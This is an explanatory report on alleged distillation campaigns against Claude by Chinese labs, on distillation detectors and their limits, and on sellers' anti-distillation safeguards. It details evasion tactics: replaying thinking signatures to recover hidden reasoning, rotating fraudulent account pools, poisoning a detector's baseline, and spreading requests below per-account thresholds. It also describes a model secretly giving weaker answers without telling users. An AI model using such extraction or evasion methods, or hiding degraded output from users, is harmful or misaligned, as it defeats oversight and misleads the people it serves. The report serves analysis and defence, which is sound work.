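Repeated prompts are better evidence because the customer usually writes them. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before it answered. Exame reports that this shared prompt let Anthropic treat the accounts as one coordinated effort. Identical text can also come from many separate customers, since a popular coding tool can send the same hidden instructions for all its users. But an ordinary programmer has little reason to request a reasoning trace in a fixed format thousands of times.

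To identify the company behind the accounts, Anthropic relies heavily on request metadata, which is information sent with each request, such as the network address it came from. In February it said that metadata had led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and had matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If it identified these employees correctly, that is strong evidence, but it doesn't show whether their employers approved the work.

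Part of Anthropic's evidence against MiniMax was that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch is better evidence that the operation was organised than that MiniMax was behind it.

Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms in some of the February cases. Their reports would be a useful check if the companies identified the laboratory without Anthropic's help. Anthropic doesn't name the companies or explain how they reached their conclusions.

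Shared proxies can also make the totals less accurate. Anthropic says some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To count each company's exchanges correctly, Anthropic would have to separate those requests instead of assigning a whole account to one company. It hasn't published its method.

The laboratories may have revealed their identities by using Claude for their own engineering. SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba used it for research on model design, and Zhipu used it to judge outputs and clean training data. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a program may reveal the employer's name, internal file names and the project's purpose.

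Anthropic doesn't say that it identified any of the companies this way, but doing so would explain some of what it knows. For example, it says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which a count of requests can't establish. It also says that Zhipu's employees switched to other models because they thought the safeguards were weaker, which suggests that Anthropic had read something they wrote.

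### Moonshot's customers

In the September report, Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, it passed on almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable lines of models.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training, which gave it realistic questions as well as good answers. The traffic was also harder to recognise as distillation, because real customers' questions vary in a way that mass-produced prompts don't. Moonshot used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most appearing to be in Singapore and Japan. If those accounts carried only the 300,000 requests, they averaged about 56 each over ten days, which would be modest use for one office worker.

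Moonshot also wanted Claude's hidden reasoning traces. Claude's API returns a code called a thinking signature in place of the full reasoning, so that the system can look up the reasoning if the conversation continues. Moonshot saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same.

Anthropic judged that one of the rerouted customers was probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. This user loaded data about one person from a video surveillance archive and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data covered hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside PLA facilities and outside institutes belonging to a state-owned electronics group. Anthropic doesn't explain why it links the user to the PLA rather than, say, the police, and it doesn't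 describe Claude's answer.

Refusing to sell to the PLA wouldn't have prevented this, because the user hadn't tried to buy Claude. Anthropic was already refusing to sell to Moonshot, which got access through fraudulent accounts. Monitoring did reveal the request, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it noticed in time to stop Claude from helping. Anthropic could presumably describe the surveillance data only because it had a record of the text, so if the request had gone through a service that keeps no prompts, monitoring might have found nothing.

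The rerouting also exposed data from Moonshot's other customers. An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company sent internal code and working login details from several major Chinese companies. DeepSeek also rerouted requests from selected customers who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. In one case, it passed on login details for a Russian government database. Anthropic says such practices probably conflict with privacy laws and the laboratories' own terms, but it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers.

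Outsiders could have tested part of this claim during the rerouting by checking Kimi's answers with the fingerprint tests that researchers used on proxy services. A test now would show only whether Moonshot's rerouting continues.

### How long the campaigns lasted

Anthropic usually reports the period over which it counted exchanges, not how long a campaign ran before anyone stopped it. For example, the 14 days in July it reports for DeepSeek could be the whole campaign or only part of it. The February disclosure gives no start dates.

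The Alibaba case shows that banning accounts may achieve little. The first pool of accounts used disposable e-mail addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that looked like home internet service. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. However much the two totals overlap, Anthropic had identified an Alibaba campaign by June 10 and was still counting Alibaba's exchanges in July.

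The companies named in February returned on a larger scale. Moonshot went from 3.4 million exchanges to 23 million, and DeepSeek from about 150,000 to more than 12 million, though some of this increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect other people's exchanges with Claude and GPT. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

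Bans may still have raised the laboratories' costs or interrupted their work. Anthropic says, for instance, that Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable after the model's safeguards interfered. But Zhipu then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, so at most it lost some time and had to use its second choice.

The laboratories could also have learned a lot before anyone stopped them. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but doesn't say how many fewer. If far fewer are enough, catching a campaign after several million exchanges does little to protect the model the laboratory has already copied from, although it may protect the next model.

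### What outsiders can check

Anthropic hasn't published the logs or lists of accounts behind its figures. It has good reasons to keep some of this private, since logs contain customers' data and would show distillers how it caught them. But without these records, nobody outside the company can check its count of exchanges or its attributions. SCSP, which takes the threat seriously, describes the numbers as a provider's allegations that nobody has independently verified.

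Anthropic could let an independent auditor examine a sample of accounts from each campaign without making the logs public. The auditor could check whether the accounts belonged to the same campaign and whether the metadata linked them to the company Anthropic named. Anthropic says it shares its findings with authorities and industry partners, but it hasn't published an outside assessment of them.

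The US agencies' September advisory supports the general accusation and names five of the same seven companies, as Stan reports. But the agencies may have relied partly on what the sellers told them.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

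This is better evidence than a rival's accusation, because the researchers described their own work. It shows that Chinese developers use American models' answers for training and see nothing shameful in it. But it can't confirm that Alibaba made 151 million exchanges with Claude or that anyone opened fraudulent accounts to get them.

### What the accused replied

The companies have said very little. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter or on the September report. Exame reports that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't comment either. No company has offered another explanation for the traffic or challenged a particular figure, but silence isn't an admission, especially for a company that may face sanctions or a lawsuit.

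The Chinese government and state media have responded in more detail. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry said that distillation was a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. A foreign ministry spokeswoman credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

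Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, criticizing Anthropic's June accusation. He called distillation a widely used way to compress models and said the allegations were meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well.

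These replies are right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and Anthropic agrees. They don't address Anthropic's more specific complaint that the laboratories used false identities to get access it had refused them.

Independent experts have raised a better objection, about what the copying achieved. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and some credited the model's technical innovations. They made these comments in July, before Anthropic described the rerouting. The September report makes a much more detailed accusation, but it still doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude, since Moonshot could have copied millions of answers and also done good engineering.

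### What the counts leave out

Suppose distillers make N exchanges with a model and the seller detects a share d of them. It reports

d × N.

We can't judge how good Anthropic's monitoring is from the 190 million exchanges it reported catching, because we don't know how many it missed. If it caught 95% of the total, it missed about 10 million, but if it caught half, it missed another 190 million. Similarly, the rise from about 16 million exchanges in February to 190 million in September could come from more distillation, better detection or both.

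The campaigns Anthropic caught were also probably the easier ones to catch. Zhipu used 273 accounts for more than 3 million exchanges in ten days, or over 1,000 per account per day. The Shanghai project needed only about 5,000 answers from o1. A laboratory that spread a job of that size over 100 accounts for a month would send fewer than two requests per account per day, which a seller looking for unusual volume would probably never notice.

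Anthropic says it hasn't observed any distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which aren't available to the general public. Restricting access may have prevented them, or Anthropic may have missed attempts made through trusted customers' accounts because they looked like the customers' own work.

The StepFun case is similarly uncertain. StepFun is one of the companies named in the US advisory, but Anthropic has not publicly accused it. StepFun may have used only other sellers' models, or Anthropic may have missed its activity or chosen not to name it.

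Distillation from purchased records of other people's exchanges with a model is probably the hardest kind to count. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such records from data vendors and used them for distillation. Nothing in the original users' traffic would have pointed to SenseTime. Anthropic may have learned of the purchases only because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software. If so, a laboratory that used its own model to write the software could have bought the same records without Anthropic finding out.

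## How reliable can a distillation detector be?

In published tests, the best detectors catch almost all distillation when it makes up a large share of the requests they examine. When it makes up only a few per cent, they miss much of it or raise too many false alarms to be useful. A seller that knows which accounts belong to the same buyer can detect distillation more easily by examining those accounts together. Sellers don't publish how their own detectors work, so the evidence comes from outside researchers, who test mostly on public data.

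### What one request reveals

A distiller's request can be identical to an ordinary customer's. Anthropic says a data analyst prompt stood out only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

A single request reveals little about whether its sender is distilling a model. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested two methods of detecting unusual text on individual requests. ("Model extraction" is the academic term for copying a model through its API.) Given one request from a distiller and one from an ordinary user, a program called DATE rated the distiller's as more unusual 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. The second method, which measures how far a request lies from the average of ordinary traffic, did so 70.1% of the time. Both had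 done much better in their original tests on other kinds of unusual text, but distillers' questions often come from encyclopaedias, exams and ordinary tasks, so they don't look unusual.

### Judging 1,500 requests at once

Liu and colleagues' own detector, which they published in June 2026, judges a batch of requests, or "window". The window can come from one account, a group of accounts or all of a seller's traffic over a short period. The detector works in four steps:

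1. The seller collects past requests that it believes are legitimate. A small model called a sentence encoder turns each one into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The seller encodes a window of 1,500 new requests in the same way.
3. It calculates how much the new window differs from batches of the old requests.
4. It flags the window if the difference is above a threshold, which it sets using legitimate traffic alone.

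The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a new window X and a reference batch Y,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where k is a similarity score between 0 and 1, x and x′ are two different requests from X, and y and y′ are two different requests from Y. If both batches contain the same mix of topics, two requests from X are about as similar as one from X and one from Y, and the terms cancel out. If half of X consists of algebra problems, those problems resemble each other more than they resemble the reference batch, so the result is positive.

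Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of legitimate batches and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the results fell below. This should produce a false-positive rate (the share of legitimate windows wrongly flagged) of about 5%, but they report 0.3%. The rate is probably lower because the detector averages each new window's score over 20 reference batches, which makes the score steadier than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. With only one reference batch, the rate was 5.3%.

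### The results

The researchers ran fourteen tests, each pairing a distiller's requests with legitimate ones. The distillers' requests came from four published extraction methods. One uses medical questions, another puts reading comprehension questions into a template, and two draw on Wikipedia text. The legitimate requests included film reviews, news articles, quiz questions and medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Eight of the fourteen tests used attacks on BERT, a much older and smaller language model than GPT or Claude.

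The table gives the average share of text windows that each of three methods flagged. PRADA is an older detector that the researchers adapted to work on these windows.

| Distiller's share of the window | MMD | Distance from the average | PRADA, adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (false positives) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
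| 50% | 100% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

MMD performs best overall. The distance method catches more at 5%, but it also flags one legitimate window in seven, far too many for a seller's staff to check.

Detection rates differed widely between the tests behind these averages. At a 5% share, MMD caught every window that contained the template questions, since a fixed template is easy to spot. In the two hardest tests it caught only 4% of windows, because the distiller's Wikipedia-based questions were very similar to the legitimate ones.

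### Where the MMD detector fails

The detector needs many requests to be reliable. In a follow-up on five of the tests, it caught 93.6% of windows with a 10% distiller share when each window held 1,500 requests, but only 4.8% when each held 100.

The detector also needs clean reference data. When the researchers replaced 5% of the reference requests with a distiller's, the detector flagged 62.7% of legitimate windows and only 0.3% of windows in which 5% of requests came from a distiller. It had learned 5% distillation as normal, so clean traffic registered as abnormal. A distiller that was active while the seller collected its reference data could therefore hide later campaigns without knowing how the detector works.

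A distiller that deliberately chose ordinary-looking requests had less success. In one test, the tactic reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but made no difference at 10% or above. It also lowered the student model's accuracy at judging film reviews from about 76% to 67%. The researchers tried only two versions of this tactic, and a determined laboratory could try many more.

A more serious problem is that real traffic changes over time. Each of the fourteen tests took its legitimate requests from a single fixed collection, but real users ask about exams in May and holidays in July. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) applied MMD to WildChat conversations week by week, with a threshold that should have given 1% false alarms. The actual rate was 11.6%, and MMD caught a campaign of maths prompts in only 60% of weeks. Khilar is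 an independent researcher and the paper is a preprint, but its test is more realistic than the original one.

### From single accounts to groups

The first detectors analyzed one account at a time, and most of them protected image classifiers. PRADA, from 2019, measured the distances between an account's successive requests, which follow a bell curve for ordinary customers but not for the artificial images used to copy a model. Its developers reported that it caught every attack with no false positives. SEAT, from 2021, counted near-identical images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of legitimate accounts. An attacker who knew about SEAT could still evade it by using 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

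Neither PRADA nor SEAT transferred to text. When Liu and colleagues ran PRADA in its original form, it flagged 51.6% of legitimate users and 49.0% of attackers. SEAT flagged 14.3% of legitimate users and 15.0% of attackers.

Two methods from 2025, QUEEN and D-ADD, also look for suspicious patterns within an account. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that this works against a distiller who is in a hurry and has only one account, because that account has to send requests very fast. A distiller with hundreds of accounts can make each one look like an ordinary user's. They consider this weakness so basic that they propose a defence that doesn't depend on detection.

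### Why volume per account is a weak signal

The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 show how much the volume per account can vary. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day in the June figures. The September figures, if we use the 3,500 accounts active at the peak, give

151 million ÷ 3,500 accounts ÷ 92 days ≈ 470 a day.

The accounts Moonshot used to forward its customers' requests averaged about six requests a day each, while Zhipu's averaged more than 1,000. A limit of 400 a day would catch many of the accounts in the second and fourth cases and few in the others. It would also catch legitimate programmers, because an automated coding tool can send hundreds of requests while working on one task. A distiller that learns the limit can stay under it by adding accounts. It would need about 63,000 accounts to make 151 million exchanges in 92 days at 26 per account per day.

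A seller can do better by looking at what each account asks as well as how much. The evidence then builds up with each request. Khilar's second preprint, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), models this as

z = ε × √v,

where v is the number of requests an account has sent, ε is how much each request differs from ordinary traffic, and z is the strength of the evidence. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and the seller acts when z reaches 6. An account can then send (6 ÷ 0.2)² = 900 requests before the seller acts. It would reach that number in two days at 470 a day, in five weeks at 26 a day, and in five months at six a day. If it forwards real customers' questions, ε may be close to zero, and the seller might never have enough evidence.

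### Finding accounts that work together

Khilar's first paper tests a monitor that looks for groups of accounts whose requests in a given week differ from the previous month's traffic in the same direction, even if each account differs only slightly. Khilar fixed the design in advance and ran the monitor on 17 weeks of conversations not used to develop it. With a false alarm rate of about 2% or less, it caught a campaign of maths prompts every week. When the distiller mixed in an equal number of natural requests, the monitor still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the set-up.

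These results come from an easy setting, in which the distiller's 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of those examined. Among 100,000 customers, 50 accounts would be 0.05%. When the distiller's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. Detection also fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign grew gradually during the weeks used to set the monitor's baseline of normal activity.

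The monitor also can't identify why accounts act alike. A group evaluating the model by running a standard set of maths problems through ten accounts set off the alarm every week. Khilar gives a general limit. If legitimate groups that behave exactly like the campaign appear in a share π of weeks, a test with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the campaign at most α ÷ π of the time. With a 1% false-alarm rate and such groups appearing in one week out of ten, no test based on the requests can catch more than 10% of these campaigns.

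Timing provides separate evidence. Suppose a distiller runs eight programs that share 40 accounts. Each program sends a request, waits for the answer and moves to another account. No more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and when one goes quiet another soon starts. Khilar's second paper measures this turn-taking with the ratio

R = Var(N) ÷ Σ Var(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i, N is the total across all the accounts, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. For unrelated customers, R is about 1. If the eight programs are each busy 80% of the time and pick accounts at random, R is about 0.2.

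Linking accounts by timing works best when the seller has already identified part of the campaign. Khilar started with a fifth of a campaign's accounts and ranked all the others by how well their timing fitted. For several common ways of sharing accounts, a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one at least 92% of the time after 20 minutes. For programs that worked through the accounts in a fixed order, the figure was 72%. If each program keeps to its own account, the timing looks just like that of separate honest customers. Ten accounts that a legitimate company shared among its programs were as easy to link as any distiller's, so a seller can use timing to tell that accounts share software, but not that anyone is distilling.

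A seller can also test a suspicious group by slowing it down at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams 82% to 98% of the time if their software switched accounts automatically.

### A million accounts

Even a very accurate detector can flag mostly innocent accounts if distillers are rare. Suppose a seller has N accounts, of which D belong to distillers. The detector catches a share s of the distillers and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else. The share of flagged accounts that really are distillers' is

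sD ÷ (sD + f(N − D)).

The table uses a million accounts, a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. According to Khilar, Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its own classifier.

| Distillers' accounts | Distillers flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are distillers' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 | 24,750 | 975 | 96% |
| 3,500 | 3,465 | 997 | 78% |
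| 350 | 347 | 1,000 | 26% |

Almost all accounts are innocent in every row, so the number of innocent accounts flagged hardly changes. A seller that banned every flagged account would cut off about 1,000 legitimate customers whether it caught 25,000 distillers' accounts or 350.

The assumed detection rate is optimistic. The 3,500 distillers make up 0.35% of all accounts, and Khilar found no usable detector when distillers were that rare. To do better, a seller would need information that Khilar's monitor didn't have, such as payment details and network addresses.

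A false-positive rate also means little unless the seller says whether it is per test, per account or per window of requests. If the seller tests every account once a week, and each test has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of legitimate accounts will be flagged at least once in a year, or about 50,000 out of a million. Liu and colleagues' 0.3% is a rate per window, so a seller with 15 million requests a day, divided into 10,000 windows of 1,500, would have about 30 false alarms a day. Staff would then have to work out which of the 1,500 requests in each flagged window, if any, had caused the alarm.

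A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the case with 350 distillers, a second check that confirms 90% of the flagged distillers and clears 95% of the flagged innocent accounts would leave about 312 distillers' accounts and 50 innocent ones. Distillers' share of the flagged accounts would rise from 26% to 86%. The improvement would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes, such as flagging companies that were evaluating the model.

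### How few examples are enough?

A detector that needs thousands of requests is of limited use if a distiller needs only hundreds. Khilar trained small models on different amounts of data and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The results depended on what each model could already do.

Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model that could already do some maths, gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 examples and nothing more from 900. It had mostly learned how to set out its answers. SmolLM2-360M, which could solve only 3.5% of the problems at first, kept improving with more data, gaining 7.5 points from 1,000 examples, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000.

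Nearly half of that last gain came from the first 1,000 examples, fewer than the 1,500 requests in one of Liu and colleagues' windows. Khilar also calculated how much a distiller would have learned by the first alarm. At 1,640 requests a week, the monitor usually detected an undisguised maths campaign in the first week, but by then the student model had already gained 8.8 points.

However, a distiller that imitated ordinary users closely enough to evade every detector gained at most 4.4 points from 3,000 requests, compared with 10.4 for one that didn't try to hide. It was hard to find enough requests that looked natural and were also useful for training. A company that forwards its own customers' questions doesn't have this problem.

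These experiments used tiny students and one kind of maths, with training answers from existing datasets rather than a frontier model, so we can't infer from them how many exchanges DeepSeek or Alibaba would need to improve a leading model. Small collections can be useful to larger students too, as Shanghai researchers showed with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The laboratories that Anthropic caught collected millions, which suggests that they thought more data was worth having, though cheap access may have encouraged them to take more than they needed. A seller could therefore miss a small project to teach one narrow skill, but would probably have a much better chance of noticing an attempt to copy many skills at once.

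### Testing the student instead

A seller that misses the requests may still find evidence in the finished student model. It can watermark its own model's answers by using a secret key to guide the random choices between likely next words. The text reads normally, but a student that trains on enough of it picks up a faint trace of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026.

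Chang and colleagues at Meta developed a way to find that trace using only the suspect model's answers. They compare those answers with the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the teacher never used in public. The probability that the real key matches better than every decoy by chance is 1 in 1,000.

At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the method identified 79% of distilled student models when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method identified 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Compressing the student didn't remove the trace, but further training on clean text weakened it. The students had at most 8.2 billion parameters and learned mainly maths, so the method may work differently on a frontier model.

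False alarms are much less of a problem when a seller tests rival models for its watermark, because it might test 50 models rather than a million accounts. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, it would expect to accuse an innocent developer about once in 20 rounds of testing. But the seller gets this evidence only after the copying has worked, and a watermark doesn't show how the developer got the text. A student model trained on a public dataset of Claude's answers could carry the same trace as one whose developer used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

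### Known customers and strangers

Distillation is much easier to detect when the seller can combine all of a verified customer's traffic. Suppose a customer makes 27,000 ordinary requests a month and 3,000 for distillation. Distillation is then 10% of the customer's traffic, and at that share MMD caught 93.7% of windows in Liu and colleagues' tests. If the same 3,000 requests come through anonymous accounts on a service that handles 30 million requests a month, they are only 0.01% of the service's traffic.

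A distiller also finds it harder to hide when the seller knows which accounts to watch. Khilar calculates that, in that case, a distiller imitating ordinary chat users could add only about 51 maths requests to nearly 20,000 over twelve weeks before the best possible test could detect it. The limit would be higher for a tutoring company, which has good reason to send maths problems every day.

Knowing some of a campaign's accounts also helps a monitor find the others. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of the accounts, it found nearly all the rest, although this test assumed the seller knew the campaign's size. A seller that can link some anonymous accounts through a shared payment card therefore gets part of the advantage it would have with a verified customer.

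False alarms do less damage when the seller can contact the customer. A company running an evaluation can explain what it is doing and show the results. A dishonest customer can give the same explanation, but has to keep it consistent with its stated business and later requests. The seller also has fewer customers to check. If it has 1,000 Chinese-owned customers and ten of them are distilling, a detector that catches 99% of distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of other customers would flag about ten distillers and one innocent company.

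Verification doesn't give the seller a clean record of a customer's normal behaviour. If the customer distills from its first day, its baseline will include distillation, so the seller would have to compare the customer with similar companies instead.

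## Can a seller stop distillation without refusing the customer?

A seller can make its model harder to copy while still serving everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that new safeguards have sharply reduced how much hidden reasoning distillers can extract. The safeguards protect final answers, code and tool use much less, because customers pay for these and a seller can't hide them.

### Anthropic's October safeguards

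On October 12, 2026, Anthropic announced several measures to protect Claude's reasoning traces, which it calls the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. In July, researchers had shown that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, but the attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

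A seller can limit what customers do with a model's hidden reasoning. Claude's API returns this reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer sends back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If the customer has changed any of these, the API returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to have the block removed and let Claude answer without it.

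This rule covers every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, including those on the three big cloud platforms. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only API accounts opened since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation abuse in new accounts. On some models, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked account, which makes it harder for distillers to move saved conversations to new accounts after a ban.

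Honest developers bear some of the burden. A coding assistant may shorten a long conversation by replacing the early messages with a summary, which counts as a change. Its developer can either switch to Anthropic's summarising tool, which is still in beta, or let the API drop the reasoning, which can mean using many more output tokens. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, don't have to do anything, so the extra work falls on companies that build their own tools, some of which compete with Claude Code.

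Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block requests that try, directly or indirectly, to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. The French technology site KultureGeek reports that the classifier covers Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic had internal and external teams attack it, then fixed the weaknesses they found.

Anthropic earlier used a two-stage system to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that uses little compute to screen the model's internal activity in every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which reads both the request and the answer. The system for distillation may differ in its details, but two stages can reduce both compute and false alarms. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of 10 million ordinary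 requests, and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those. The more powerful classifier has to read only 500,000 requests, and the seller blocks 5,000 ordinary ones, or 0.05% of the total.

Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1% of requests, a coding assistant that sends 1,000 requests a day would trigger about one false alarm a day. The errors would probably be uneven across customers, so the classifier might often block a researcher who studies how models reason and never block a hotel.

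Anthropic also limits persistent abusers' use of Claude and bans accounts, which costs it some revenue. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a distiller would still collect about 250,000 exchanges in two hours.

Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, in cases where it believes its filters are wrong less than 0.1% of the time. A distiller who tries hundreds of wordings to find one that works may now have to pay for the failed attempts. The charge won't deter someone using a stolen card, and an honest customer may have to pay for a request that Anthropic blocked by mistake.

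### How much extraction has fallen

Anthropic said the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company measured this on its own platform, and no outside auditor appears to have checked the figure.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if the safeguards pushed distillers towards methods it recognises less often, its count would fall by more than the real total. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 billion tokens a month and Anthropic recognised 90 billion. If they now extract 20 billion and it recognises 6 billion, its count has fallen fifteenfold but the real total only fivefold.

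Anthropic's range is also wide. A hundredth of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 1.5 million, while a tenth would be about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for the three February campaigns combined.

Distillers had also had little time to adapt, since the rule for new accounts was six weeks old when Anthropic announced its figures. KultureGeek reports that the company hadn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt to beat the new safeguards. Some distillers may have gone to another seller. The US agencies' September advisory described distillers switching automatically to other access routes after a block, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

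Even a tenfold fall would be a real gain if it lasted. A student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can get, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large American sellers founded.

The safeguards also reduce the benefit of refusing a customer. They apply to fraudulent accounts as well as honest ones, so the seller doesn't have to know who the buyer is. If they cut the harm from distillation to a tenth on both kinds of account, refusing a buyer prevents only a tenth as much of that harm as it would without them.

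### Answering from a weaker model

A seller can also answer a suspicious request with a weaker model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it used Opus 4.8 to answer requests that its classifiers linked to distillation, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and told the user each time. A customer flagged by mistake got a somewhat worse answer but kept their account.

The fallback protected Fable by sending suspected distillers to Opus 4.8, but this gave limited protection against distillation because Opus 4.8 was worth copying too. According to Anthropic, Zhipu was extracting Opus 4.8's reasoning that June and July.

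Anthropic had built a separate safeguard into Fable 5 for requests about developing frontier models, such as help with designing AI chips or building training systems. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the model less effective without telling the user, by altering the prompt or adjusting the model itself. Anthropic disclosed this in a technical document called a system card but not in the launch announcement. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

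If a seller secretly gave suspected distillers worse answers, developers' objections to Claude Fable's silent safeguard would apply equally, even though that safeguard wasn't aimed at distillation. In *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critic argued that users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so the seller loses complaints that would help it correct its classifier. The safeguard could also grow to cover more requests without anyone noticing. The critic's friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger it, and they hesitated to use Fable at all.

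The best argument for secrecy is that visible warnings let attackers see which attempts have failed, which helps them find one that works. But a distiller may look for hidden changes. The US agencies say that the Chinese companies tried to find out whether sellers had altered their models' behaviour to frustrate extraction. Ordinary developers have less reason to run such tests, so honest customers might take longer than distillers to discover a secret safeguard. One commenter on the critic's essay made a similar argument. Another doubted it, because someone who has never seen a model's full abilities may not notice that they have been reduced.

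Anthropic reversed the policy by June 11, within days of the launch, and began openly sending these requests to Opus 4.8 as well. Another commenter said the change came with many more false positives, which Anthropic hoped to reduce.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI described similar defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026. It trains its models to resist extraction, screens requests and answers with classifiers, and adds checks to the API. It also investigates groups of accounts that appear to work together. It takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

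OpenAI tested the defences with automated attacks by six AI models that adapted to the system's responses, according to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The table gives the average success rates.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
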